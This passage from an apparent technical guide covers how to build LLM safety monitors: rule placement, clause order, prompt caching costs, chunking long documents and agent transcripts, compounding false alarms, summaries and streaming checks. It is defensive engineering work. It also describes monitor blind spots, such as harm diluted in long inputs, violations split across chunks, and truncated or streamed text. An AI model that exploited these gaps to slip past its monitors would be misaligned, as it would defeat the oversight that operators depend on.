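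An operator with a long in-prompt specification needs something closer to OpenAI's arrangement for biology and self-harm, in which the first stage checks only the subject of the content. That stage needs no update when a rule within the subject changes. But a rule about a new subject will have no effect until the first stage starts passing on that kind of content.

### Thirty rules of 200 tokens

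Suppose a policy has 30 independent rules of 200 tokens each, or 6,000 tokens in total, and a selector can pick the four most relevant. The table compares how many tokens the monitor reads for a 500-token message and for the 40,000-token report, excluding fixed instructions and the tokens the selector reads. The report columns use the same 512-token reserve and 200-token overlap as before.

| | Message | Report, 8,192-token window | Report, usable length of 4,096 |
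|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 30 rules together | 1 call, 6,500 | 27 calls, 207,200 | Rules don't fit |
| One rule per call | 30 calls, 21,000 | 180 calls, 1,266,000 | 390 calls, 1,350,000 |
| Four selected rules | 1 call, 1,300 | 6 calls, 45,800 | 16 calls, 55,800 |

Checking one rule per call costs the most whenever the full policy fits in the context. If false alarms were independent, each of the 30 calls would also need a false positive rate below 0.07% to keep the overall rate at 2%.

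The selector reads the fewest tokens, but suppose it leaves out the right rule 3% of the time. If the monitor catches 90% of violations with all 30 rules in the prompt, then to match that it must catch at least 92.8% when the right rule is among the four selected, because 0.97 × 92.8% is 90%. A guard model that is less accurate with long policies might well improve that much, but a strong frontier model might not. For the service with 100 harmful messages a day, the monitor would check about three of them without the right rule. These would probably be similar messages each time, worded unlike the rule they break, so running the check again wouldn't help. Selecting eight rules instead of four would add 800 tokens per message, which is worthwhile if it prevents most of these misses.

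A staged monitor could use even less compute. If a first stage that used almost no compute sent 5.5% of messages to a second, the second stage would read 358 tokens per message, averaged over all messages, even with all 30 rules in its prompt. But Cunningham and colleagues got the 5.5% figure with a monitor for a narrow set of weapons risks, and a first stage covering 30 varied rules would probably send more messages to the second.

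### The case for keeping the full text

When the full policy is in the prompt, anyone with access to the logs can see exactly which rules the monitor received. If a user appeals a block, the operator can produce the policy, the content and, with many models, the written reasoning. A constitution used for training shows what its writers intended, but not what the classifier learned from the examples.

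A policy is also easiest to change when its full text is in the prompt. OpenAI often launches new models with strict policies and adjusts those policies as it learns more about the risks, which would be awkward if each adjustment required retraining.

| | To change a rule | What a reviewer can inspect | Cost | Typical cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Edit the prompt | All rules supplied, often the reasoning | Every rule in every call | Monitor overlooks the decisive clause |
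| Trained rules | Regenerate data and retrain | Constitution, examples and score | Low per check, high per change | Outdated or badly learned boundary |
| Latent reasoning | Edit the prompt | Rules supplied and rule cited | Every rule, little output | Faulty reasoning that nobody can read |
| Selected rules | Edit the rule and retest the selector | Rules selected | Few rules plus a search | Right rule left out |
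| One rule per call | Edit one prompt | A verdict for every rule | Content read once per rule | Rule judged without its conditions |
| Cheap first stage | Edit the prompt, sometimes retrain the first stage | Full record only for escalated content | Low if little is escalated | First stage lets the content through |

Logging the rules doesn't prove that they decided the verdict, as DynaGuard's results show. In an appeal, an operator can check this by deleting the rule the monitor cited and rerunning the same content. If the monitor still flags it and no other rule applies, the cited rule was probably not the reason for the block, and a person should decide the case.

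## Placing the rules and ordering their clauses

An operator who keeps the full specification in the prompt still has to decide where to put it relative to the content and how to order its clauses. In experiments, moving the rules has made little overall difference to accuracy, although it can multiply the cost of running the monitor. Reordering the clauses changes some monitors' verdicts, but nobody has found an order that suits all of them.

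### Before the content, after it, or both

At each token, a language model can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so it can use the rules while processing the content only if they come first. Placing the rules last puts them close to the point where the model writes its verdict. Putting a copy at each end offers both advantages but doubles the space the rules take up in the context.

AI developers give different advice on where to put instructions in a prompt. McMillan (2026) reports in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that Anthropic recommends putting them at the end of a long prompt, and adds that no controlled comparison has validated such guidance. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 recommended putting them at both ends, or at the beginning if they appear only once. Both companies were advising on general-purpose models rather than monitors.

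Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, tested one instruction in every combination of three positions: in the system message, just before the question and after the question. The instruction told models to reason under eight headings and not to choose an answer too early. Seven models answered 300 medical multiple-choice questions. With a single copy of the instruction, 88.8% of responses passed all eight automatic checks when it was in the system message, 92.6% when it was just before the question and 89.3% when it was after the question. Putting the instruction last therefore brought no general gain.

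A second copy raised the average pass rate from 90.2% to 93.2%, but the models still picked the right answer 60.21% of the time. Although they were instructed not to commit to an answer too early, they did so in 2.3% of responses with two copies, up from 1.5% with one.

A monitor's verdict is more like the answer than the headings, so a second copy might reduce the number of replies that software can't parse without helping the monitor catch more harm. A second copy can also have side effects. In a follow-up where software edited the models' reasoning as they wrote it, a second copy raised the success rate from 84.2% to 97.1% on the condition the software was designed for, but lowered it from 78.6% to 73.8% on a neighbouring condition.

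Results on competition maths problems are similar. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) moved a one-line instruction from after the problem to before it, and scores changed by less than two points. Rerunning an identical set-up changed scores by up to 1.4 points.

All of those questions were short, and distance may matter more in a long document. In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the sentence missing from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The instruction and the candidate sentences normally stood at the end. Moving this block nearer the start or to the middle improved accuracy on gaps close to it and reduced accuracy on gaps further away. The task differs from moderation, and the block included candidate sentences as well as the instruction. But if moving rules has the same effect, it mostly changes which part of the document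 the monitor checks best. An operator who always puts the harmful passage in the same spot when testing placements could easily mistake that shift for an improvement.

For a guard model, the sensible starting point is the developer's prompt template, because the model may apply a policy badly if the policy appears somewhere it never did in training. For a general-purpose model, a reasonable default is to put the rules before the content and a one-sentence reminder of the question after it.

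A full second copy of the policy is hard to justify in a small window. In the running case, with a usable length of 4,096 tokens, a second copy raises the number of calls from 14 to 17 for a 500-token policy and from 19 to 41 for a 1,200-token policy. A 40-token reminder adds no calls in either case.

### Reminders inside a long transcript

An agent's transcript has natural places for reminders because it consists of separate steps. After each tool call (a step in which the agent runs a command or uses another program), Martin and Roger inserted a reminder telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. They had noticed that monitors could spot a planted command if the transcript stopped right after it.

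The reminders helped with these obvious commands but not with the subtler firewall cases when 300,000 tokens of harmless activity stood on each side. This may be because a reminder gets the monitor to recheck the latest step, which is enough if the step looks bad by itself but helps less if the monitor has to connect it with something far away. Still, a 30-token reminder after each of 1,000 tool calls adds only 30,000 tokens, or 6%, to a transcript of 500,000.

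Even without reminders, the prompt in these experiments had instructions both before and after the transcript. The categories of harm and the question came before it, and the guidance on legitimate activity and the answer format came after it. Martin and Roger describe the prompt as similar to one that Anthropic uses to monitor transcripts after the fact. The layout is therefore an example of what practitioners do, but they did not test whether another layout works better.

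### Why caching favours putting the rules first

Prompt caching relies on the same one-way processing. Later text can't change what the model computes for earlier tokens, so a provider can reuse stored results up to the first token that differs from an earlier call. The model has to process the rest again. A fixed specification therefore has to come before the user's message to be cached, because the message changes with each call.

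The table compares four layouts for a 4,000-token specification and 500-token messages at a million checks a day, using GPT-6 Astra's standard and cached rates ($10 and $1 per million tokens). It assumes the rules are in the cache for every call and excludes the cost of output.

| Layout | Cached tokens per call | New tokens per call | Cost per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules, message | 4,000 | 500 | $9,000 |
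| Rules, message, 50-token reminder | 4,000 | 550 | $9,500 |
| Message, rules | 0 | 4,500 | $45,000 |
| Rules, message, rules again | 4,000 | 4,500 | $49,000 |

Putting the rules last costs five times as much as putting them first. None of the placement studies found an accuracy gain that obviously justifies the extra cost.

Services that make few calls save less from caching, because cached text expires when no call uses it for a while, and some providers charge extra to store it. Short policies may not qualify for caching. In 2025, OpenAI cached only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, so a 500-token policy followed by changing content got no discount.

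Details that change between calls, such as a date, a user name or a case number, belong after the rules. A timestamp on the first line would prevent all reuse. Administrative details can also affect the verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, added version numbers, review notes and similar details to a safety policy, and between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of those changes were random variation, but there is little reason to include such details in the prompt.

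The best order reverses when many calls check the same content against different rules. Suppose GPT-6 Astra checks the 40,000-token report against thirty separate 100-token questions. If the question comes first, the calls can't reuse the report, and the input costs about $12. Putting the report first lets 29 of the 30 calls read it from the cache, which reduces the input cost to about $1.60. This saving requires the first call to finish processing the report before the others start.

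### The case for putting the decisive clause first

Some of the case for opening the specification with the decisive clause rests on truncation. If software shortens an overlong prompt by cutting its end, whatever stands first survives. How much protection this gives depends on the layout:

| | Software cuts the end | Software cuts the start |
|---|---|---|
| Rules before content | End of the content disappears | First clauses disappear |
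| Content before rules | Last clauses disappear | Start of the content disappears |

Putting the decisive clause first in the rules protects it only when the rules follow the content and the software cuts the end. When the rules come before the content and the software cuts the start, as a chat program may do when it drops the oldest text, the software removes the first clause before the others. The decisive clause is then safest at the end of the rules.

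Suppose the guard model with the 8,192-token window has 3,000 tokens of rules and a reserve of 512, and the software miscounts and sends it 6,000 tokens of content. The total is 1,320 tokens too long. If the software cuts the excess from the start, it removes 44% of the rules. Moving one clause to a safer position wouldn't prevent that loss. The software should refuse to send a prompt that is too long, so that the choice of clause order doesn't need to account for truncation.

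A second difficulty is that the decisive clause depends on the case. In a policy with thirty rules, each kind of violation has a different decisive clause, and only one clause can come first. At most, the argument supports starting with the most serious rule or the one that settles the most cases.

The other reason to put it first is that early text may carry more weight. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, pairs of short texts that recommended different answers. On average across 13 pairs of answers, the model leaned towards the first text under all ten wordings, though the strength of this preference varied about fivefold. By the published figures, swapping the two texts changed the odds of an answer by a factor of about 1.4 under one wording and 5.9 under another. When framing competed directly with order, presenting a text as an official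 guideline or a recent update had roughly four times as much effect as its position.

Clauses in a policy seldom conflict like this, except when one is an exception to another. Stating the priority in words, such as "This exception overrides rule 3", is then safer than relying on order. Because labels have so much influence, the prompt should also mark where the content being checked begins and ends, and state that nothing inside it counts as a rule.

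### Tests on monitors

Few experiments have measured the effect of reordering a monitor's rules. Li and colleagues, who developed the guard model LPG, tested four other models with the rules in original, reversed and shuffled order.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Same verdict in every order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.64% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in words | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.13% |
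| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.66% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.73% |

Between 11% and 34% of items got a different verdict in at least one order. DynaGuard lost more than seven points of accuracy, and GuardReasoner gained more than six. An operator choosing between the two based on the original order would overstate the gap between them by a factor of three.

The experiment doesn't support putting the decisive clause first, because it didn't control for the violated rule's position. It also didn't include repeat runs of the unchanged order, so some of the changes may be random. Any yes-or-no measure with the same averages as the consistency rates would have equally large standard deviations, though Li and colleagues treat their size as a further sign of arbitrary changes.

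Weng and colleagues tested monitors that judged records of AI agents' work under a written safety policy. To measure random variation, they had the monitors judge each record three times with an identical prompt, then again with reworded or rearranged versions of the policy. Three people had to agree that each version preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope and exceptions.

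One rewrite moved the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front. It changed 9.1% of verdicts by DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.6% by Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.7% by GPT-5.4-mini. These figures exclude the rate at which identical runs disagreed. The larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no change beyond its normal variation. The paper calls this the worst rewrite for each of the three most affected models, but its table shows that rearranging sentence grammar affected Gemini more, at 10.4%.

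These figures count changed verdicts, some of which may be improvements. In the paper's example, an agent correctly refuses a clearly illegal request. The monitor labeled this refusal unsafe in every run until the exceptions were moved to the front, and then labeled it safe, which looks like a correction. The experiment therefore shows that an exception's position can affect the verdict, but not which position is better.

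Another version listed the conditions for a safe verdict before those for an unsafe one, and three of the four smaller models shifted towards "safe". This fits the idea that models give more weight to early text, but this version also changed which verdict models should favour when the evidence is unclear, so the order may not be the cause.

Training can make a guard model less dependent on the order of its rules. *SingGuard* trained its model on complete policies, partial policies, single rules and merged rules, with varied titles and numbering, so that the model could not rely on a fixed sequence. *AdaGuard* also shuffled the rules. Operators can check a guard model's documentation for this kind of training, though doing so doesn't replace testing the model.

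### Graders, coding agents and lists of instructions

Grading writing against a rubric is similar to a monitor's task. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six models score stories and news summaries from 1 to 5 on several criteria at once, and rotated the order of the criteria. A criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 tests, one for each model and criterion. The average gap between the best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the model and the kind of text, and the largest gap was 0.80. If a monitor scores severity and blocks everything above a threshold, gaps of that size could determine whether it blocks borderline content.

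The effect of order varied by model. When the researchers rotated the descriptions of the five possible scores, gpt-oss-20b chose whichever came first too often and Gemma-3-27B whichever came last, while gpt-oss-120b chose nearly evenly across positions. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference.

Order matters less in studies where a model has to obey rules as it writes. McMillan told Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to begin every function with a particular comment, and tested the rule at five different positions in a 250-line instruction file. The agent complied in 67.7% of functions with the rule at the top, 64.0% in the centre and 61.8% at the bottom. Differences this small could easily arise by chance, and the study can rule out only effects above about six points. The task mattered far more, as the agent complied in 45.1% of functions when reworking existing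 code and 71.3% when building a new dashboard.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested five models with two to ten instructions about the form of an answer, such as a minimum word count. Compliance fell as the list grew, from 88% to 66% for the best model. But the models generally followed instructions in the middle of the list no less often than those at the ends, and no pattern by position held across the models. Some of the decline came from pairs of instructions that were hard to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any.

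The graders' results deserve more weight here, because a monitor also applies several criteria to a text that someone else wrote. They suggest that order can matter, and that the direction of the effect depends on the model. The results on conflicting instructions suggest that it is worth trying to find and rewrite conflicting clauses before reordering any.

### Verdict-first output

Advice to put the decisive clause first applies to the rules the monitor receives. It is easy to confuse with advice to put the verdict first, which applies to what the monitor writes. An operator can combine any clause order with either form of output.

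If a monitor writes "unsafe" before its explanation, the explanation can't improve the verdict. But this order keeps the verdict from being cut off if the reply runs out of room, as it would be if the reasoning came first. Models with a separate reasoning phase can partly avoid this choice. In the tests by Martin and Roger, the models with extended reasoning did it before writing "true" or "false". The reserve still has to cover the hidden reasoning.

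### The shuffle test

Since published results can't tell an operator how a particular monitor will respond to a particular policy, the operator should measure it:

1. Collect several hundred labelled items. The set for testing clause removals will usually do.
2. Run the unchanged specification three times on every item, and work out how often two runs disagree. This is the noise rate. It won't necessarily be zero even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, it ranged from 0.7% to 6.8%.
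3. Make about five random orders. Keep each rule together with its exceptions, and correct any cross-references such as "see rule 4".
4. Run each shuffled version once, and work out how often its verdicts differ from those of a single run of the original.
5. Subtract the noise rate. Reorder the clauses only if a clear excess remains and a particular order produces better verdicts.

Step 4 compares single runs because the noise rate is also measured by comparing single runs. A majority vote over three runs varies less than a single run, so using it as the reference would understate the effect. Weng and colleagues used a majority vote, which may be why some of their results are slightly below zero.

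The number of items determines how small an effect the test can detect. By one calculation, with a noise rate of 5%, about 185 items give an 80% chance of detecting an excess of five percentage points. Detecting an excess of three points with the same probability takes 477 items.

Suppose an operator tests 400 items. Two runs of the original policy disagree on 12 of them (3%), and a shuffled version disagrees with the original on 36 (9%). The six-point difference means that order affects this monitor. With 3,000 tokens of rules and 500 of content, the whole test takes 3,200 calls and 11.2 million tokens, which cost $112 at GPT-6 Astra's standard rate.

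The operator then checks whether any order is better than the original. Suppose the best of the five changes 20 verdicts, 15 of them from wrong to right. A single order would do at least that well by chance only about 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five would is about 10%. The operator should therefore confirm that order on fresh items before adopting it.

Often no order will be clearly best, even though shuffling changes many verdicts. The most useful result is then the set of items whose verdicts keep changing, because they may reveal an ambiguous clause or an exception with no stated priority. If rewriting the clauses doesn't help, the operator can run several orders and combine the verdicts. In grading experiments by Xu and colleagues, averaging over ten orders improved agreement with human scores. Three orders gave about 70% of that improvement, while repeating one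 order ten times gave only 8%. Using three orders triples the number of calls, but the provider can cache each order if it stays fixed.

If shuffling the clauses changes no more verdicts than noise does, the operator can use whichever order is easiest for people to read and maintain. This applies only to the policy and model tested. Of the four smaller models Weng and colleagues compared, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewriting under one policy and the most sensitive under another.

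## Splitting long content into chunks

Even with short, well-placed rules, the 40,000-token report in the running case is far too long for a guard model with a usable length of 4,096 tokens. The operator has to split the report into chunks, have the monitor judge each one, and combine the verdicts. Chunking restores much of the detection that monitors lose on long inputs, because a harmful paragraph makes up a larger share of a short chunk. But each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm, and a monitor that sees one chunk at a time can't connect it with the others.

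### The procedure

1. Choose the chunk size. A good starting point is the largest piece that keeps the whole call within the usable length, since smaller pieces need more calls. With 500 tokens of rules, that is 3,084 tokens of content.
2. Choose the overlap. It should be at least as long as the longest passage that has to stay in one piece, here 200 tokens.
3. Cut at a natural boundary, such as the end of a paragraph or message, if there is one near the limit.
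4. Send the full specification with every chunk, and add a line after it saying that the text is an excerpt. The monitor remembers nothing between calls, so without the rules it would fall back on its general idea of harm.
5. Flag the whole content if the monitor flags any chunk, and record which chunk it was.

The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, as Meta recommends for Prompt Guard. A larger overlap keeps longer passages whole in at least one chunk, but each chunk then covers less new text. Raising the overlap from 200 tokens to 1,000 increases the number of calls for the report from 14 to 19.

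### How much detection chunking restores

Chen and colleagues tested chunking on six guard models. They split each input into non-overlapping chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and flagged the whole input if any chunk was flagged. For 32,768-word inputs, the average F1 score rose from 40.21 without splitting to 78.10 with 256-word chunks.

For 256-word inputs, the unsplit call scored 82.71, against 81.92 for the best chunk size. Splitting can't fully explain that small gap, because chunk sizes of 256 and 512 words both leave a 256-word input in one piece, yet both scored 81.70. Scores were about equal for 512-word inputs, and chunking was clearly better from 1,024 words upwards.

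The table shows the averages at 32,768 words. The recall figures for split inputs are estimates based on the F1 scores and false positive rates.

| Chunk size | Chunks | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No splitting | 1 | 40.21 | 29% | 16% |
| 512 words | 64 | 77.54 | about 79% | 34.93% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78.10 | about 85% | 45.40% |
| 128 words | 256 | 77.36 | about 90% | 57.72% |
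| 64 words | 512 | 76.06 | about 95% | 75.45% |

The F1 scores of the four chunk sizes are within about two points of one another, but the false positive rate more than doubles from the largest chunks to the smallest. F1 barely reflects this because 58% of the test items are harmful, so false alarms lower the score much less than they would in real traffic. If a service handled 100,000 documents of this length a day, 100 of them harmful, 512-word chunks would catch about 79 of the harmful ones and raise about 35,000 false alarms. Most operators would find even the best chunk size in this table unusable without a further check on the flagged chunks.

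The benefit also depends on the guard. Averaged over five tests, a version of chunking that adapts to the input raised NemotronGuardV3's score by 40 points, Qwen3Guard's in its strict setting by less than two, and PolyGuard's not at all. The last two already handled long inputs fairly well, so an operator using them would make many more calls for little gain. Chunking also helped when the filler around the harmful passage wasn't from Wikipedia. The six guards' average F1 rose by 24 points with conversations, 12 with computer code and 17 with Chinese text.

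The chunks in these tests were at most 512 words long, but the running case's 3,084 tokens are about 2,300 words. A monitor should handle a chunk that long about as well as an unsplit input of the same length, and the six guards averaged an F1 of only 66.74 on unsplit inputs of 2,048 words. Large chunks are therefore safe only if the operator has measured the monitor's usable length.

### Routing by length

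The best chunk size varied with the input's length, so Chen and colleagues built a lookup table for each guard. The table has eight length ranges for prompts and eight for answers, and each entry stores the setting that scored best on the development data, which could be not to split. The guard first checks the whole input. If it outputs "unsafe", that verdict is final. Otherwise, the software looks up the setting and runs the guard again on the chunks.

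On the main test, this raised the average F1 from 64.86 to 82.03 but also raised the false positive rate from 16.92% to 29.40%. Recall rose on two sets of deliberately hostile long prompts, from 73.59% to 100% on one and from 65.00% to 81.25% on the other. Neither set contains harmless items, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

Most of the gain came from chunking itself. Using a fixed chunk size raised the average score over the five tests from 61.77 to 82.16, and the full routing system reached 83.56. An operator can reasonably start with one chunk size and split only inputs that don't fit in one chunk.

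Routing multiplied the tokens read by 1.44 at 256 words and by 2.94 at 32,768 words. The content is read once in the first call and again in chunks, which accounts for about 2 of the 2.94. Most of the rest presumably comes from repeating the guards' fixed instructions with every chunk.

The overhead could be much higher for an operator with a long policy. Checking the report in 256-word chunks would take 118 calls. These calls would process about 99,000 tokens with a 500-token policy and 394,000 with a 3,000-token one, not counting the first call on the whole report.

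### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability p. It clears the chunk with probability 1 − p and, if its errors are independent, clears all N chunks of a harmless document with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

To keep the rate for whole documents at q, the operator needs a rate per chunk of

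p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/N)

For small q, this is roughly q divided by N. The table applies both formulas to the running case.

| Rules and total length per call | Calls | Documents wrongly flagged if p = 1% | p needed for 1% of documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 tokens, 8,192 | 6 | 5.9% | 0.167% |
| 3,000 tokens, 8,192 | 9 | 8.6% | 0.112% |
| 500 tokens, 4,096 | 14 | 13.1% | 0.072% |
| 6,000 tokens, 8,192 | 27 | 23.8% | 0.037% |
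| 3,000 tokens, 4,096 | 104 | 64.8% | 0.010% |

A longer specification raises the number of false alarms even if the monitor is just as accurate on each chunk. Lengthening it from 500 tokens to 6,000 quadruples the share of harmless reports that the monitor flags, because the monitor has to read each report in more pieces.

A per-chunk rate of 0.037% is hard to reach but possible. Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Anthropic's classifiers for weapons risks on real traffic, and the classifiers refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries. But Anthropic trained them specifically for that narrow subject. In tests by Park and colleagues, a monitor with a broader policy in its prompt wrongly blocked 3.0% of harmless prompts. At that rate, 27 independent calls would flag 56% of harmless documents.

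Rates this low are also hard to verify. The operator would need about 8,100 harmless chunks with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.037%. Running whole documents through the finished system is simpler. If the system flags none of 300 harmless documents, the operator can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than 1%. This test requires no assumption about how errors in different chunks are related.

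### When errors are not independent

The formula is exact only if errors in different chunks are independent. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks (hidden signals that identify AI-written text), describes a similar problem when a detector tries several tokenizers on the same text. It explains that extra tests add no false alarms if they always make the same errors, whereas independent tests add the full amount. With six tokenizers, the measured false-alarm rate was close to the rate expected from independent tests.

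A monitor's errors on chunks of the same document are probably partly correlated. If it misreads one page of a pharmacology textbook, it may well misread twenty. False alarms would then be concentrated in fewer documents than the formula predicts. This would lower the overall share of documents wrongly flagged, but a hospital whose reports all cover such subjects would still see many false alarms.

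Chen and colleagues measured false positive rates far below what a naive use of the formula would predict. On harmless 256-word inputs read in one piece, the guards' false positive rate was 14.22%. With 64 chunks, the rate was 34.93%, although a false alarm would be almost certain if every chunk independently had the 14.22% rate.

The main reason is probably that the chunks differ. The 14.22% comes from benchmark items, some of which test designers wrote to look harmful, while nearly all the other chunks contain only Wikipedia text. The published figures imply that, at 32,768 words, the guards wrongly flagged roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of these filler chunks. Even that low rate brought the total to 34.93% with 64 chunks and 75.45% with 512.

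Ordinary text may produce more false alarms, because guard models had already screened this filler. Real reports include news of violence, medical advice and court testimony, and nobody removes the difficult passages first. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on harmless documents from its own service.

False alarms can also make recall look better than it is. Suppose a monitor catches the harmful paragraph 70% of the time and p is 1%. With 26 other chunks in the document, it flags the document 77% of the time, because it sometimes misses the harmful paragraph but flags a harmless chunk.

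*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in tests on records of coding agents' work. A guardrail with 847 text patterns had 86% recall, but more than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. When testing, the operator should count a detection only if the flagged chunk contains at least part of the harmful passage.

### Other ways to combine the verdicts

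Requiring two flagged chunks instead of one would cut the false alarm rate for 27 calls from 23.8% to 3.0%. But in the running case, the offending paragraph usually lies in a single chunk, so the monitor would miss it most of the time. Requiring two flags suits harm that recurs, such as harassment throughout a long conversation. Averaging the chunks' scores has the same weakness as averaging token scores in a probe, because the harmless chunks dilute the harmful one.

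A monitor that gives a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict gives the operator finer control. The operator can take the highest score among a document's chunks and set the threshold on whole documents to keep false alarms acceptable. Longer documents need a higher threshold, which lowers recall.

A second look at flagged chunks is often the better solution. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per chunk, a harmless document of 27 chunks has 0.27 flagged chunks on average, so a monitor that uses more compute per chunk can check them without adding much to the total. To bring the false-alarm rate for whole documents down to 1%, the second monitor has to clear about 96% of the false alarms. It can also read the neighbouring chunks, which helps when a quotation has been split from the sentence that introduces it. The journalist's report of a broker's recommendation, for example, looks like investment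 advice if the attribution is in the previous chunk. As in any staged monitor, though, the second look can also dismiss a real violation.

### Harm that no single chunk contains

A monitor that checks each chunk separately can't detect harm that depends on content in different chunks. Each message in a conversation may be unremarkable, while the conversation as a whole amounts to harassment. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, yet break the rules by doing one after the other. Improving the monitor's accuracy on single chunks doesn't help, because "safe" is the correct verdict on each of them.

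An overlap helps only if the related parts are close together. Passing along all the earlier content doesn't always help. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared detectors that saw only an agent's current step with detectors that saw all the steps so far, at the same rate of false alarms. When one step gave the attack away, both kinds did almost equally well. Another test used less conspicuous attacks and withheld the length of each step, which could serve as a clue. In that test, seeing the earlier steps helped all five models in one environment but hurt four of the five in another.

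### Notes carried forward

Each call can pass the next one short notes about what has happened so far instead of the full earlier text. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a system that grades coding agents' transcripts this way. It splits a transcript into pieces up to a maximum length, keeping each action with its result, and carries a sliding memory from one piece to the next. A final step combines the partial assessments. The system judges the quality of the agents' work rather than its safety, so it isn't evidence that notes help a monitor catch harm.

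Notes need little space. In the running case, 200 tokens of notes raise the number of calls from 14 to 15. The bigger drawback is delay, because each call has to wait for the previous one instead of running in parallel. Mistakes in the notes also persist. If the monitor leaves out a detail from the third chunk, which may have seemed unimportant at the time, no later call can recover it. The prompt should mark the notes as part of the content being checked, because they come from text that the operator doesn't control.

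### Summaries judged together

Anthropic needed to detect spread-out harm when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and one request doesn't reveal which. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), describe the solution:

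1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It reports on the patterns of use, assigns a level of harm, and cites representative interactions.
3. Human reviewers read the report. If it suggests a violation, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

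The instructions also tell the model to flag harmful behaviour that the specification doesn't explicitly cover. In one such case, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether there was harm. For a user with 300 interactions, a 2% failure rate means about six summaries with important gaps. The ratings also cover computer use in general, but omissions matter most in the rare harmful interactions. Sumers and colleagues say that the reports on overall patterns were highly reliable but give no recall or false positive rate for them.

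The same method works for one long document. In the running example, 14 chunk summaries of 200 tokens each total 2,800 tokens, which fit into one more call alongside the 500-token policy. With a 3,000-token policy, the 104 summaries would total 20,800 tokens, but each call has room for only 584 tokens of content. The operator would then need either several layers of summaries, losing detail at each layer, or a second monitor with a longer usable length.

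The call that writes the summaries should at least receive a list of the facts that determine whether content breaks a rule. Leaving the rules out entirely would free more of the context for content, but the summaries could then omit details that matter. Under the short investment rule, for example, naming the Alder Bond Fund is a violation and a general remark about bond funds is not, but the summary "gives advice on retirement savings" would fit either. Summaries also work better as an addition to the chunk verdicts than as a replacement, because they can easily lose the exact wording of a single paragraph.

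### A second pass over the whole

After the chunks have passed, a monitor with a larger window can read the entire content in one call. This is the only remedy here that loses no text, but monitors often miss harm in a single long input, which was also a problem before splitting. The whole-document pass should therefore look for connections between parts and leave single harmful passages to the chunk calls. The operator can't reserve it for documents with a flagged chunk, because it is meant to find harm that isn't visible in any single chunk. If running it on everything costs too much, the operator can choose documents by risk, such as those from new accounts, and add a random sample of the rest.

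### Repeated checks during an agent's session

An agent's transcript grows as it works, so a monitor can judge it several times before it is complete. Martin and Roger tested this by cutting off transcripts after an action and giving the monitor everything up to that point. More frequent checks improved detection because the monitor had more chances to see a harmful action while it was still recent. Checking during the session also makes it possible to stop the agent before it does further damage.

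The disadvantage is that every check rereads the earlier steps. In a session of 500,000 tokens, checking every 50,000 tokens takes ten checks that read 2.75 million tokens in total, 5.5 times the length of the transcript. Checking every 10,000 tokens takes 50 checks and 12.75 million tokens. Caching makes this much cheaper. Checking only after certain actions, such as sending data or changing permissions, would reduce the number of checks, but the operator has to know in advance which actions matter.

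Repeated checks raise more false alarms too, but probably fewer than the formula predicts, because the monitor reads mostly the same text each time. The operator should measure the false alarm rate over whole sessions.

### Answers that arrive in pieces

A chatbot's answer appears a few words at a time, so a monitor that checks it before it is complete has to work in chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes software that by default checks an answer every 200 tokens and includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk.

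Smaller chunks reach the user sooner, but they require more checks, and each check repeats the rules. A 1,000-token answer takes five checks at the default chunk size and 20 with the 50-token chunks that NVIDIA suggests for speed. With a 3,000-token policy, the monitor would process 15,000 tokens of rules in the first case and 60,000 in the second. If each check had a 1% false positive rate and errors were independent, the monitor would interrupt 4.9% of harmless answers with five checks and 18.2% with 20.

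NVIDIA's default also sends each chunk to the user before checking it, so a user may read up to 200 tokens of a harmful passage before the answer stops. Operators can reverse the order, but this adds a delay before each chunk.

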